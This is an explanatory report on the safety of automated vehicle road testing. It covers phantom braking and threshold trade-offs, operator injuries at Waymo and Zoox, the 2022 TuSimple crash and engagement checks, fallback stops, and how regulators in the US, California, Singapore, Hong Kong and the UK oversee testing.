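False alarms can occur even when every component works as designed. Lathi, Shanbhag and Dingli (2026), in *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, describe such a case, in which an automated truck stops on a clear road because an overpass has cast a sharp shadow across the lane. PlusAI (2026), which develops automated trucks, later analysed a scenario in which a truck brakes at highway speed for a plastic bag. It divided the scenario into a flaw (the software cannot tell whether light debris is dangerous), a trigger (the bag) and a situation (a car following closely). The harm depends on all three, so engineers can reduce the risk by improving how the software recognises debris or by changing how the truck brakes when a car is close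 behind.

Braking by mistake, which might otherwise be harmless, can cause a crash when another car is behind. Suppose a test car and the car behind it are travelling at 39 mph, one second apart, and the test car brakes at 7 m/s² for a bag. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate, but still hits the test car at a closing speed of about 23 mph. If the test car had braked at 3 m/s², the same driver would easily have avoided the collision.

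Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA was investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless objects beside the road.

### Choosing a braking threshold

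Engineers have to decide how sure the software must be before it brakes hard. A low threshold catches more real hazards but causes more needless stops. Suppose that in every 100,000 miles a prototype meets one emergency in which only hard braking prevents a crash, and 1,000 harmless things, such as shadows and bags, that it could mistake for an emergency. The table compares three invented threshold settings. It assumes that one needless stop in 200 causes a rear-end crash in dense traffic, and one in 5,000 does on a nearly empty road.

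| Threshold | Emergencies missed | Needless hard stops per 100,000 miles | Crashes per 100,000 miles, dense traffic | Crashes per 100,000 miles, nearly empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 50 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 5% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| High | 20% | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The medium threshold is best in dense traffic and the low one on the empty road. A car with rear-facing sensors could therefore brake on weaker evidence when nobody is behind it.

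The best threshold also depends on who gets hurt. If the missed emergencies involve pedestrians and the needless stops mostly dent bumpers, a company might count each missed emergency as ten times as bad as a rear-end crash. The low threshold is then best even in dense traffic, with a weighted total of 0.35 against 0.53 for the medium one.

Even a well-chosen threshold may seem wrong to people in the car. As with attention alerts, false alarms outnumber correct ones when real cases are rare, and the medium setting produces about five needless hard stops for every justified one. Operators and engineers may therefore want to raise the threshold or switch the braking off, although either change would cause more crashes.

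Braking gently while the software confirms a hazard can ease the dilemma. From 39 mph, a car that brakes fully at once stops in 22 metres. If the software waits a second to confirm the hazard and then brakes fully, as Uber's design allowed in some emergencies, the car needs 39 metres. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during that second and fully afterwards, it needs 31 metres, recovering about half of the lost distance. The driver following one second behind would also just manage to stop. If the alarm is false, the occupants feel only a brief, moderate slowdown.

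*Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, by Koopman, supports counting every crash when choosing a braking threshold, including the rear-end crashes a company may be tempted to ignore because the law often blames the driver behind. It describes a hypothetical robotaxi that brakes harder than people expect and has twice the crash rate of human drivers. None of the crashes are legally its fault, but people are still injured in them. This argument doesn't justify a high threshold if that would mean hitting more pedestrians.

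### Injuries to operators at Waymo and Zoox

Hard braking can injure the test operator even without a collision. The news site TechCrunch examined injury records that employers filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Engadget dates TechCrunch's article to September 2026, but Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* covered its findings on 30 August.

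SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries to test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Transdev, which employs operators for Waymo, reported 11 of them in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most came from hard braking. An injury from an unexplained stop kept an operator in Phoenix off work for more than 150 days.

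Some of the braking may have been correct. SlashGear describes a Waymo vehicle that braked so hard for children in its path that the operator needed 175 days off work. In another case, a Waymo vehicle unexpectedly reversed, and its spinning steering wheel caught the operator's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Companies that want operators to keep their hands near the wheel for a quick takeover also expose them to this kind of injury.

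Zoox operators described repeated hard braking for debris that was not there. They also described total shutdowns of the automated system, called "nogo" events, which stop the vehicle abruptly. Zoox recalled its software in 2025 after NHTSA investigated sudden braking, and Zoox said the recall fixed that defect. Current operators told TechCrunch that the modified Toyota Highlanders used for testing were still braking too hard in July 2026.

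Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and that it has driven tens of millions of miles with operators. Zoox said that it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its fleet had covered. Gizmodo reports that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, expanded and drove more test miles. A higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk per mile.

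The federal records cannot settle the question. The 2026 edition of OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* has a field for the total hours worked by all of an establishment's employees, including any who never supervise a vehicle. It has no field for miles driven, whether the ADS was on or whether the obstacle was real. Those details appear only if the employer included them in the accident description, parts of which OSHA may redact.

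The records also leave out some workplaces. According to the 2024 edition of OSHA's dictionary, only establishments with at least 100 employees in designated high-hazard industries must submit case details, so a small contractor's depot might never appear. The data show that test vehicles have seriously injured some operators, but not which company's vehicles are more dangerous or how many of the stops were needless.

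### The TuSimple truck and checks before engagement

Manoeuvre limits and engagement checks would have helped in a truck crash that TuSimple initially blamed on the crew. On 6 April 2022, a truck with TuSimple's automated driving system (ADS) was travelling on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. The two tried to engage the ADS before its computer had initialised. The truck veered left across the highway and hit a concrete barrier.

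According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck turned because its system executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the software should have erased. A truck travelling at 65 mph covers 2.7 miles in that time.

The Drive describes dashcam footage in which the steering wheel jerks left, the truck nearly clips a pickup and the driver steers right. The truck's left front corner touched the barrier before he regained control. The contact scuffed a tyre and damaged a radar unit, and nobody reported an injury. The driver apparently reacted promptly but still could not prevent the impact.

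In its report to NHTSA, TuSimple called the crash "a failed attempt to engage the system as a result of human error", as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that this account was misleading because the ADS had turned the wheel. They named three common safeguards, each addressing a different part of the failure.

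- **An engagement check.** The driver should not be able to switch on a system that isn't working properly. Here the software would have refused because the computer had not initialised.
- **An age limit on commands.** The truck should ignore any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old. At 65 mph, it travels only about 60 centimetres in that time.
- **A steering limit.** The system should never allow so sharp a turn at 65 mph.

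The physics behind a steering limit is simple. A vehicle following a curve of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of

$$a_{\text{side}} = \frac{v^2}{r}$$

To keep lateral acceleration below 2 m/s², a truck needs a curve radius of at least about 22 metres at 15 mph and 420 metres at 65 mph. Software can apply this limit regardless of why the ADS issued a steering command, so it also protects against commands that are recent but wrong. The limit must still permit some sharp steering at speed for emergencies, and a truck can drift into the next lane without exceeding it.

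The safety driver also depended on the steering wheel to override the ADS. Before the crash, safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always shut the system off, and managers had dismissed their concerns, according to people The Wall Street Journal interviewed. TuSimple said it actively seeks and reviews employees' safety concerns. The newspaper did not report that this fault occurred in Tucson, but if the complaint was accurate, the company was relying on operators to correct the system with a control that did not always work.

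TuSimple grounded its fleet and changed the software so that nobody could engage the ADS unless the computer was fully functional. A former engineer told The Wall Street Journal that the change was long overdue. In August 2022, TuSimple's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, took responsibility for what he called a "correctable flaw" but attributed the crash to human error, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible.

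The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, opened a safety compliance investigation in May 2022. In March 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that the agency had closed it without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened its own investigation, although NHTSA staff had joined a visit to the Tucson site. The announcement includes no official finding on the cause, so the outcome does not support the claim that the crew alone were to blame.

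The crew made a mistake by skipping part of the start-up procedure. But that procedure is an administrative control, and it failed with two trained people in the cab. TuSimple's software now checks the computer, so the procedure is no longer needed to guard against this mistake. Four months before the crash, TuSimple (2021) had promised "discipline in analysis and design" in a safety framework for its driverless pilot.

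An engagement check covers only the conditions that engineers think to include. Besides checking the state of the computer, they could require working sensors, brakes that respond to a test signal and a location within the operational design domain. They could also compare the first steering command with the current position of the wheel, and block engagement if the two differ by more than a few degrees. Uber's car in Tempe might have passed all these checks, because its failure began later, when it encountered a pedestrian it could not classify.

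### What redundant computers and brakes protect against

If a component fails, a backup can keep the vehicle under control long enough to stop. BGR reports that Waymo's vehicles have backup computing and braking systems that can stop them if the main ones fail. Zoox's robotaxi combines several braking technologies with an independent emergency brake.

Suppose a braking computer fails once in 10,000 hours. Two independent computers would both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of failures affect both computers, perhaps because they share a power supply, both would fail about once in a million hours. The backup still helps greatly, but shared failures account for almost all of the remaining risk, and adding a third computer on the same power supply would barely reduce it.

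Redundancy does not correct errors in how the software interprets the road. A second computer running the same program on the same images will brake for the same shadow. Protecting against such errors requires a system with different sensors or different software, which is the reason to keep an independent AEB.

### Whether it is safe to stop in a traffic lane

A minimal risk condition is a stable state for the vehicle, but it may be dangerous for the people around it. Depending on what still works, a vehicle with a fault may be able to drive to a car park, pull onto the shoulder, stop gradually in its lane or brake hard at once. A vehicle whose main computer has failed can pull over if it has a good backup, but one that can no longer sense the road may have to stop where it is.

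If a test vehicle stops for 15 minutes in a motorway lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 300 drivers have to avoid it. If one in 10,000 drivers fails to do so, the stop has a 3% chance of causing a collision. Driving on to the next exit with a backup computer would be safer if the chance of a crash on the way was, say, 0.1%. With no working sensors, driving on would almost certainly be worse than stopping.

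If an alert operator takes over and clears the lane within ten seconds, only about three drivers have to avoid the vehicle, and the chance of a collision falls to about 0.03%. This is a good reason for the vehicle to alert the operator as soon as it detects a fault, instead of after it has stopped.

A vehicle braking from 65 mph at 2 m/s² takes about 15 seconds to stop, which gives drivers behind time to notice and change lanes. At 7 m/s², it stops in about four seconds. A "nogo" shutdown that brakes abruptly at high speed therefore creates a new hazard in response to an internal fault, even when the road ahead is clear and the vehicle could have slowed gradually.

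When a driverless vehicle stops in the road, nobody is there to move it. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road, and that robotaxis have also blocked traffic in San Antonio, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Atlanta. Even if one stopped vehicle poses little risk, a hundred stopped at once by a shared fault can block the routes that other drivers and ambulances would use to get around them. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi suddenly stopped while turning left. A car that stops partway through a left turn may be in the path of oncoming traffic.

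Pulling over is not always safer than stopping in the lane. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. After a collision, a vehicle should stay where it is, even if it is blocking a lane, until somebody has checked that no one is underneath or beside it. The operator of a test vehicle can get out and make this check.

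## What regulators require and how they enforce it

No federal rule covered Uber's decisions to cut its crews to one person and switch off Volvo's automatic braking, and Arizona did not require a permit for the tests. Governments can set conditions for the operator, the vehicle or the company's management, and they have chosen very different combinations.

### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

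The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot make rules, issue fines or stop a test programme. In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) made six recommendations to four recipients and asked each to reply within 90 days. Federal law requires the US transport secretary to answer such letters, but not to follow the recommendations.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | What the recipient did afterwards |
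|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and evaluate these reports continually | Kept self-assessments voluntary, ordered companies to report crashes (2021) and proposed a voluntary review programme (2025) |
| State of Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit | Passed a law in 2021 that allows testing without such an application |
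| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the system recommended to Arizona | Issued revised guidelines for states in 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving division | Finish introducing a safety management system | Became part of another developer, Aurora, in January 2021, three years before Uber had expected to finish |

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA check whether each company had suitable safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement, if applicable". It also recommended that Arizona require companies to plan for inattentive operators and explain how they would prevent crashes or make them less severe. The NTSB did not recommend that anyone mandate a camera, automatic braking or a second crew member, but under either recommendation a company would have had to explain how it would protect pedestrians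 when the operator looked away.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not meet the NTSB's recommendation for a self-assessment before testing, because it requires reports only after a crash. The voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 comes closer, since it would include a review of a company's safety case and management. But a company with weak safeguards could choose not to join.

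Arizona could act against a particular company even without a permit system, and its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the fatal crash. The NTSB's recommendation would have given the state a chance to object before the crash.

### What NHTSA can do

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while states license drivers and decide who may test automated vehicles. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before they go on the road, so it acts mostly after a crash or a complaint.

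NHTSA's crash-reporting order regularly brings it new cases. According to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that June, companies had reported 927 crashes in the previous 12 months. Since 2021, they had reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths. NHTSA can penalise a company that doesn't report properly. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its early reports of the San Francisco crash left out that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian.

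If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis. It can then order a recall, which the company may contest in court. Companies usually file a recall themselves before NHTSA orders one, as Avride did. When Avride filed, its three main software fixes had been in every affected vehicle for more than three months.

Defect law applies to vehicles and equipment, so it suits bad software better than bad supervision. NHTSA can ask a company about its operators, and it said it would in the Avride case. But a tired operator is not a defect in a car, and a recall is an awkward way to make a company shorten its shifts. This may be one reason Avride's recall report does not mention retraining. Heavy trucks are an exception, because the FMCSA limits their drivers' hours.

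### California's rules for operators and companies

California requires a permit for all testing on public roads. Thirty-six companies hold a permit to test with an operator on board, according to the California State Assembly. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, a little over half of them with an operator.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to watch the surroundings and supervise both the vehicle and the automated driving system (ADS), and who must be able to take over immediately. The DMV says it added this detail to clarify which tasks it expects of test drivers.

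The definition describes an attentive operator but does not ensure that the operator pays attention. The matching rule bars a company from testing unless a test driver is in the seat and "tasked with supervising" the vehicle. On a literal reading, a company complies by assigning the task, even if the operator then watches a television show.

Other requirements are easier to check. The company must certify that each operator is competent, and it may not let anyone else operate the vehicle. Since 2018, operators have had to complete training, have three years of driving experience and have no more than one point on their licence. They must have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years and must not have been at fault in a collision that caused death or serious injury. The company must enrol in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in their drivers' records. If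 it changes its training programme, it must file a revised permit application.

The largest new requirement is that every company applying for a permit describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover up to 14 elements, depending on the permit, and two of them relate directly to what went wrong in Tempe.

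- **Safety management.** The company must describe its safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, the same four components that the NTSB recommended to Uber. It must also give examples of incidents that it detected and how it dealt with them.
- **Vehicle integration.** The description may cover changes to the original vehicle and their effect on its built-in safety features. An applicant in Uber's position could use this part to disclose that it had switched off the factory braking, though "may" leaves room to omit it.

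None of these provisions requires real-time driver monitoring. A company could install cameras with alarms or try to persuade the California DMV that a second crew member and regular video review are enough. The DMV says no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it asks companies to state which standards and methods they used. They submit a description of their evidence rather than all the evidence, which may be technical and very long. The DMV may consult outside experts, whereas the NTSB wanted Arizona to have an expert group evaluate every application.

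### How much the mileage requirement proves

The new rules also require companies to test with an operator for a minimum distance before they can get a driverless permit: 50,000 miles for light vehicles, 10,000 for low-speed vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, of which 100,000 must be in California.

These distances let the company and the DMV collect data, but they are too short to establish a low crash rate. If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the highest crash rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is roughly

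$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 50,000 miles, that is one crash per 17,000 miles, and for 500,000 miles, it is one per 167,000. The record would also include the operator's corrections, as in any test with an operator on board.

### What companies must report to California

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report disengagements, including every time an operator took over for safety. The California DMV dropped the requirement because the reports mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures and did not give it meaningful information about safety. Companies now report a takeover only if the operator was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from driving reliably.

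There was a good case for dropping the old count. Journalists and investors used it to rank companies, so a developer could look better by telling its operators to wait longer before intervening. But the new count may leave out the takeovers that matter most.

Suppose operators take control 200 times in a month. In 150 cases they are being cautious, in 10 a sensor or computer has failed, and in 40 the equipment works but the ADS is about to make a dangerous mistake, such as turning across a pedestrian's path. The old report would contain all 200 events, while the new one would contain 10 or 50, depending on whether the company treats such mistakes as malfunctions. If it reports only 10, the DMV would not learn about the 40 mistakes that most require an attentive operator.

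Companies must also report hard braking by the ADS on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph). Each report gives the location, the type of object that seemed to trigger the braking and the drop in speed. The phantom stops that injured operators at Zoox would be easier to spot in this data than in workplace injury records.

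The limits leave gaps because they exclude hard braking on 25 mph residential streets. A company can also reduce its total by making the ADS less likely to brake, which would mean more missed emergencies. The DMV therefore needs to read the braking reports alongside the crash reports, which companies must now file for every type of permit.

### Graduated penalties and the Pony.ai case

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it rarely did. When Cruise's vehicles blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

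The DMV can now order such a cut. It can also restrict the hours, roads or weather in which a company operates, or require an operator in the vehicle under certain conditions. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

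As with discipline inside a company, smaller penalties may deter more effectively because the regulator is more likely to use them.

The clearest case of enforcement over operators involved Pony.ai, which now works with ComfortDelGro in Singapore. In October 2021 one of its driverless test vehicles hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, California, and the DMV suspended its driverless permit. In May 2022 the DMV revoked the company's separate permit for testing with operators because Pony.ai had failed to monitor their driving records. The California State Assembly treats the two events as one and describes the suspension as a revocation. It reports that by the end of 2022 the DMV had again given Pony.ai a permit, which required a safety driver.

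The DMV could enforce this rule easily because it keeps the driving records. It has no comparable record of where operators look. Pony.ai lost its permit for failing to check its operators' driving records, which is a useful but limited administrative control. A company whose operators had clean records could have kept testing without any driver monitoring.

### Singapore: track tests, local pauses and a public report

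Singapore tests a vehicle on a track before allowing it on public roads. In this first assessment, the vehicle must react to stationary and moving obstacles and make emergency stops, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro to test self-driving shuttles in Punggol*. Operators then ride along during road testing and the first public rides. Companies must demonstrate automatic braking in the track test, while California leaves this to the safety case.

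LTA can stop testing at the site of an incident. Grab had to pause testing within two days of a near miss with a girl at a Punggol crossing on 5 November 2026, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). The pause covers all similar junctions with signals and pedestrian crossings. On the same day, a ComfortDelGro vehicle hesitated during a U-turn, and the company paused testing at that junction, according to The Straits Times.

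At those junctions, a pause eliminates the hazard, and elimination is the most effective measure in NIOSH's hierarchy. A pause works well when the fault depends on the type of road, but it would have been less useful against Avride's lane changes, which could go wrong on any road with more than one lane.

LTA's first quarterly report, published on 4 December 2026, covers January to September and adds four later incidents. Passenger vehicles drove about 189,300 km with no accidents, but The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) explains that an event counts as an accident only if somebody was hurt or killed. Two vehicles that other motorists hit from behind therefore appear only as incidents.

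The absence of accidents proves very little about the fleet's safety. Human-driven vehicles in Singapore had 0.37 accidents per million kilometres in 2025. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.07 accidents over 189,300 km, so most groups of drivers covering that distance would also have had none. The fleet would need about 8 million accident-free kilometres to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, that would take about 20 years, though a larger fleet would need less time.

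LTA classed two of the seven incidents as traffic violations by the automated vehicle. In one, a Grab vehicle braked as it approached a green light. In the other, a ComfortDelGro vehicle stopped in a yellow box, the marked area of a junction that traffic must keep clear. The operator on board reported the second violation, and the company changed its software.

### Hong Kong: detailed duties with criminal penalties

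Hong Kong's rules for operators are the most detailed of the five systems compared here. The Transport Department's *Code of Practice for Trial and Pilot Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires at least 50 hours of training in the vehicle, including 10 hours of taking over in dangerous conditions. Operators need another 50 hours before they carry passengers or goods. The skills test covers the ability to maintain concentration, and operators must retake it after more than three months away.

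The code limits operators to eight hours of work a day and normally to two hours of continuous operation, followed by a break of at least 15 minutes. It also bans them from using hand-held communication devices, even when the ADS is driving, except to control the vehicle. The department may adjust the two-hour limit to suit the system's maturity, but longer stretches would be risky with a mature prototype because it is harder to supervise.

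The code also includes technical requirements. The vehicle should warn if the operator is not available or ready to take over. The company should have a procedure for monitoring the operator and capturing moments of distraction. If the operator does not respond to a takeover request, the vehicle should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Together these amount to a loose requirement for real-time driver monitoring. The code does not specify how long an operator may look away before the warning, or how many lapses the system must detect. The automatic stop also depends on a takeover request, so it would not help in a case like Tempe, though the warning might.

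Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, although a court may consider it as evidence. But the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026), for a trial around the airport, require the licence holder to follow the relevant parts of the code, and anyone who uses a vehicle in breach of the licence conditions may face a fine and two years in prison. Because the code mostly uses the word "should", a defendant might still dispute how strict a particular duty is.

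The licence holder also sends the department monthly figures on system failures, takeover requests, manual takeovers and near misses, with details of each. California has stopped collecting general counts of takeovers, and the figures that The Business Times and The Straits Times cite from Singapore's report do not include them. Hong Kong's regulator could use the details of each case to ask for simulations of what would have happened without the operator. It can also examine cabin video from 90 seconds before an accident to 30 seconds after.

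### Taking the operator out of the vehicle

On 23 July 2026, Hong Kong allowed Baidu's vehicles to run on Airport Island with no operator inside. The Transport Department based its approval on test reports, several site inspections and a remote-operation trial that began in February, according to its *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau*. By default, the code calls for 30,000 km of open-road testing with an operator on board before vehicles run without one, and another 10,000 km under remote supervision before commercial use.

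Nobody sits in the trial vehicles, but backup operators in a control centre will still monitor individual vehicles, according to the transport commissioner (TVB News, *Fully driverless auto vehicle trials on Airport Island*, 2026). The Standard (2026) reports that the department will inspect the sites regularly and require monthly reports.

Moving operators to a control centre makes rules easier to enforce. Under the February licence conditions, a responsible officer must be present, keep tired operators off duty and forbid unauthorised devices. A lone operator in a car has no supervisor nearby. But a remote operator sees the road through cameras and a network. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds in each direction means the vehicle travels more than eight metres further before the brakes respond.

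In August, Hong Kong licensed a trial of four autonomous cars between two railway stations in Kowloon. *Autonomous vehicles trial approved* (2026) specifies that an operator will remain inside each car.

### The United Kingdom's trialling code

The United Kingdom does not require a special permit for a trial with a safety driver or operator. The government's code of practice, first published in 2015, explains that companies may test on any public road if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and someone inside or outside it is ready, able and willing to take control. The code also advises companies to train operators, manage their fatigue, and prepare a safety case and a public version of it.

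The trialling code is guidance, so a company does not commit an offence merely by ignoring it, though a court may take the failure into account. Ordinary traffic law, including the ban on hand-held phones, still applies to the person at the wheel. Most of the enforceable duties therefore fall on that person, and most of the company's duties are advisory. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate legal framework for authorising self-driving vehicles and licensing their operators, but does not make the code law.

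| Jurisdiction | Rules for operators | Real-time monitoring of operators | Automated fallback while testing with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None specific to testing; hours limits for truckers | Not required | Not required |
| California | Mandatory training and driving-record checks | Not required by the permit conditions or safety-case elements | Not required; the operator may perform the fallback |
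| Singapore | Operator on board; takeover conditions specified in advance | Not part of the mandatory track test | Emergency stops tested on a track |
| Hong Kong | Mandatory through the licence | Warning if the operator is not ready, through the licence | Required after an unanswered takeover request, through the licence |
| United Kingdom | Traffic law, plus an advisory code | Not mandatory | Not mandatory |

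### Prescribing technology or asking companies to justify themselves

California's approach is usefully flexible. A slow campus shuttle and a 40-ton truck do not need the same safeguards, and a rule written around today's equipment can become outdated. If a regulator had mandated driver monitoring when steering-wheel sensors were the usual method, test fleets might have ended up with devices that don't work when the ADS is steering.

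A safety case makes the company think through how its safeguards might fail together. It can cover management decisions, such as cutting the crew, that an equipment rule would miss. The company also knows its system far better than the regulator does.

However, the company has an interest in a favourable conclusion. Uber had a reason for each of its decisions, and a well-written document could have made them all sound prudent. The reviewer would have had to ask what would happen if the operator looked down for six seconds while a pedestrian crossed the road.

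That takes time and expertise. With 36 permits that last two years each, the DMV can expect about 18 renewals a year, plus new applications and changes. A small team of specialists could examine that many in depth, but mainly checking whether each required heading is present would add little protection.

A fixed requirement is easier to enforce. It also keeps companies from saving money by falling below a shared minimum. Without one, a company that pays for a second crew member or a better camera has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

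The two approaches can work together if the regulator prescribes results instead of equipment. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires new cars to avoid hitting test vehicles and pedestrian dummies but lets manufacturers choose the sensors. A regulator of road testing could similarly require that an alarm sound within three seconds of the operator looking away, and that the vehicle brake for a pedestrian dummy crossing its path while the ADS is on. The company would justify everything else, including crew size and shift length, in its safety case.

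Such requirements would also be simple to verify. An inspector could test the alarm on a closed track by sitting in the driver's seat and looking down for four seconds.
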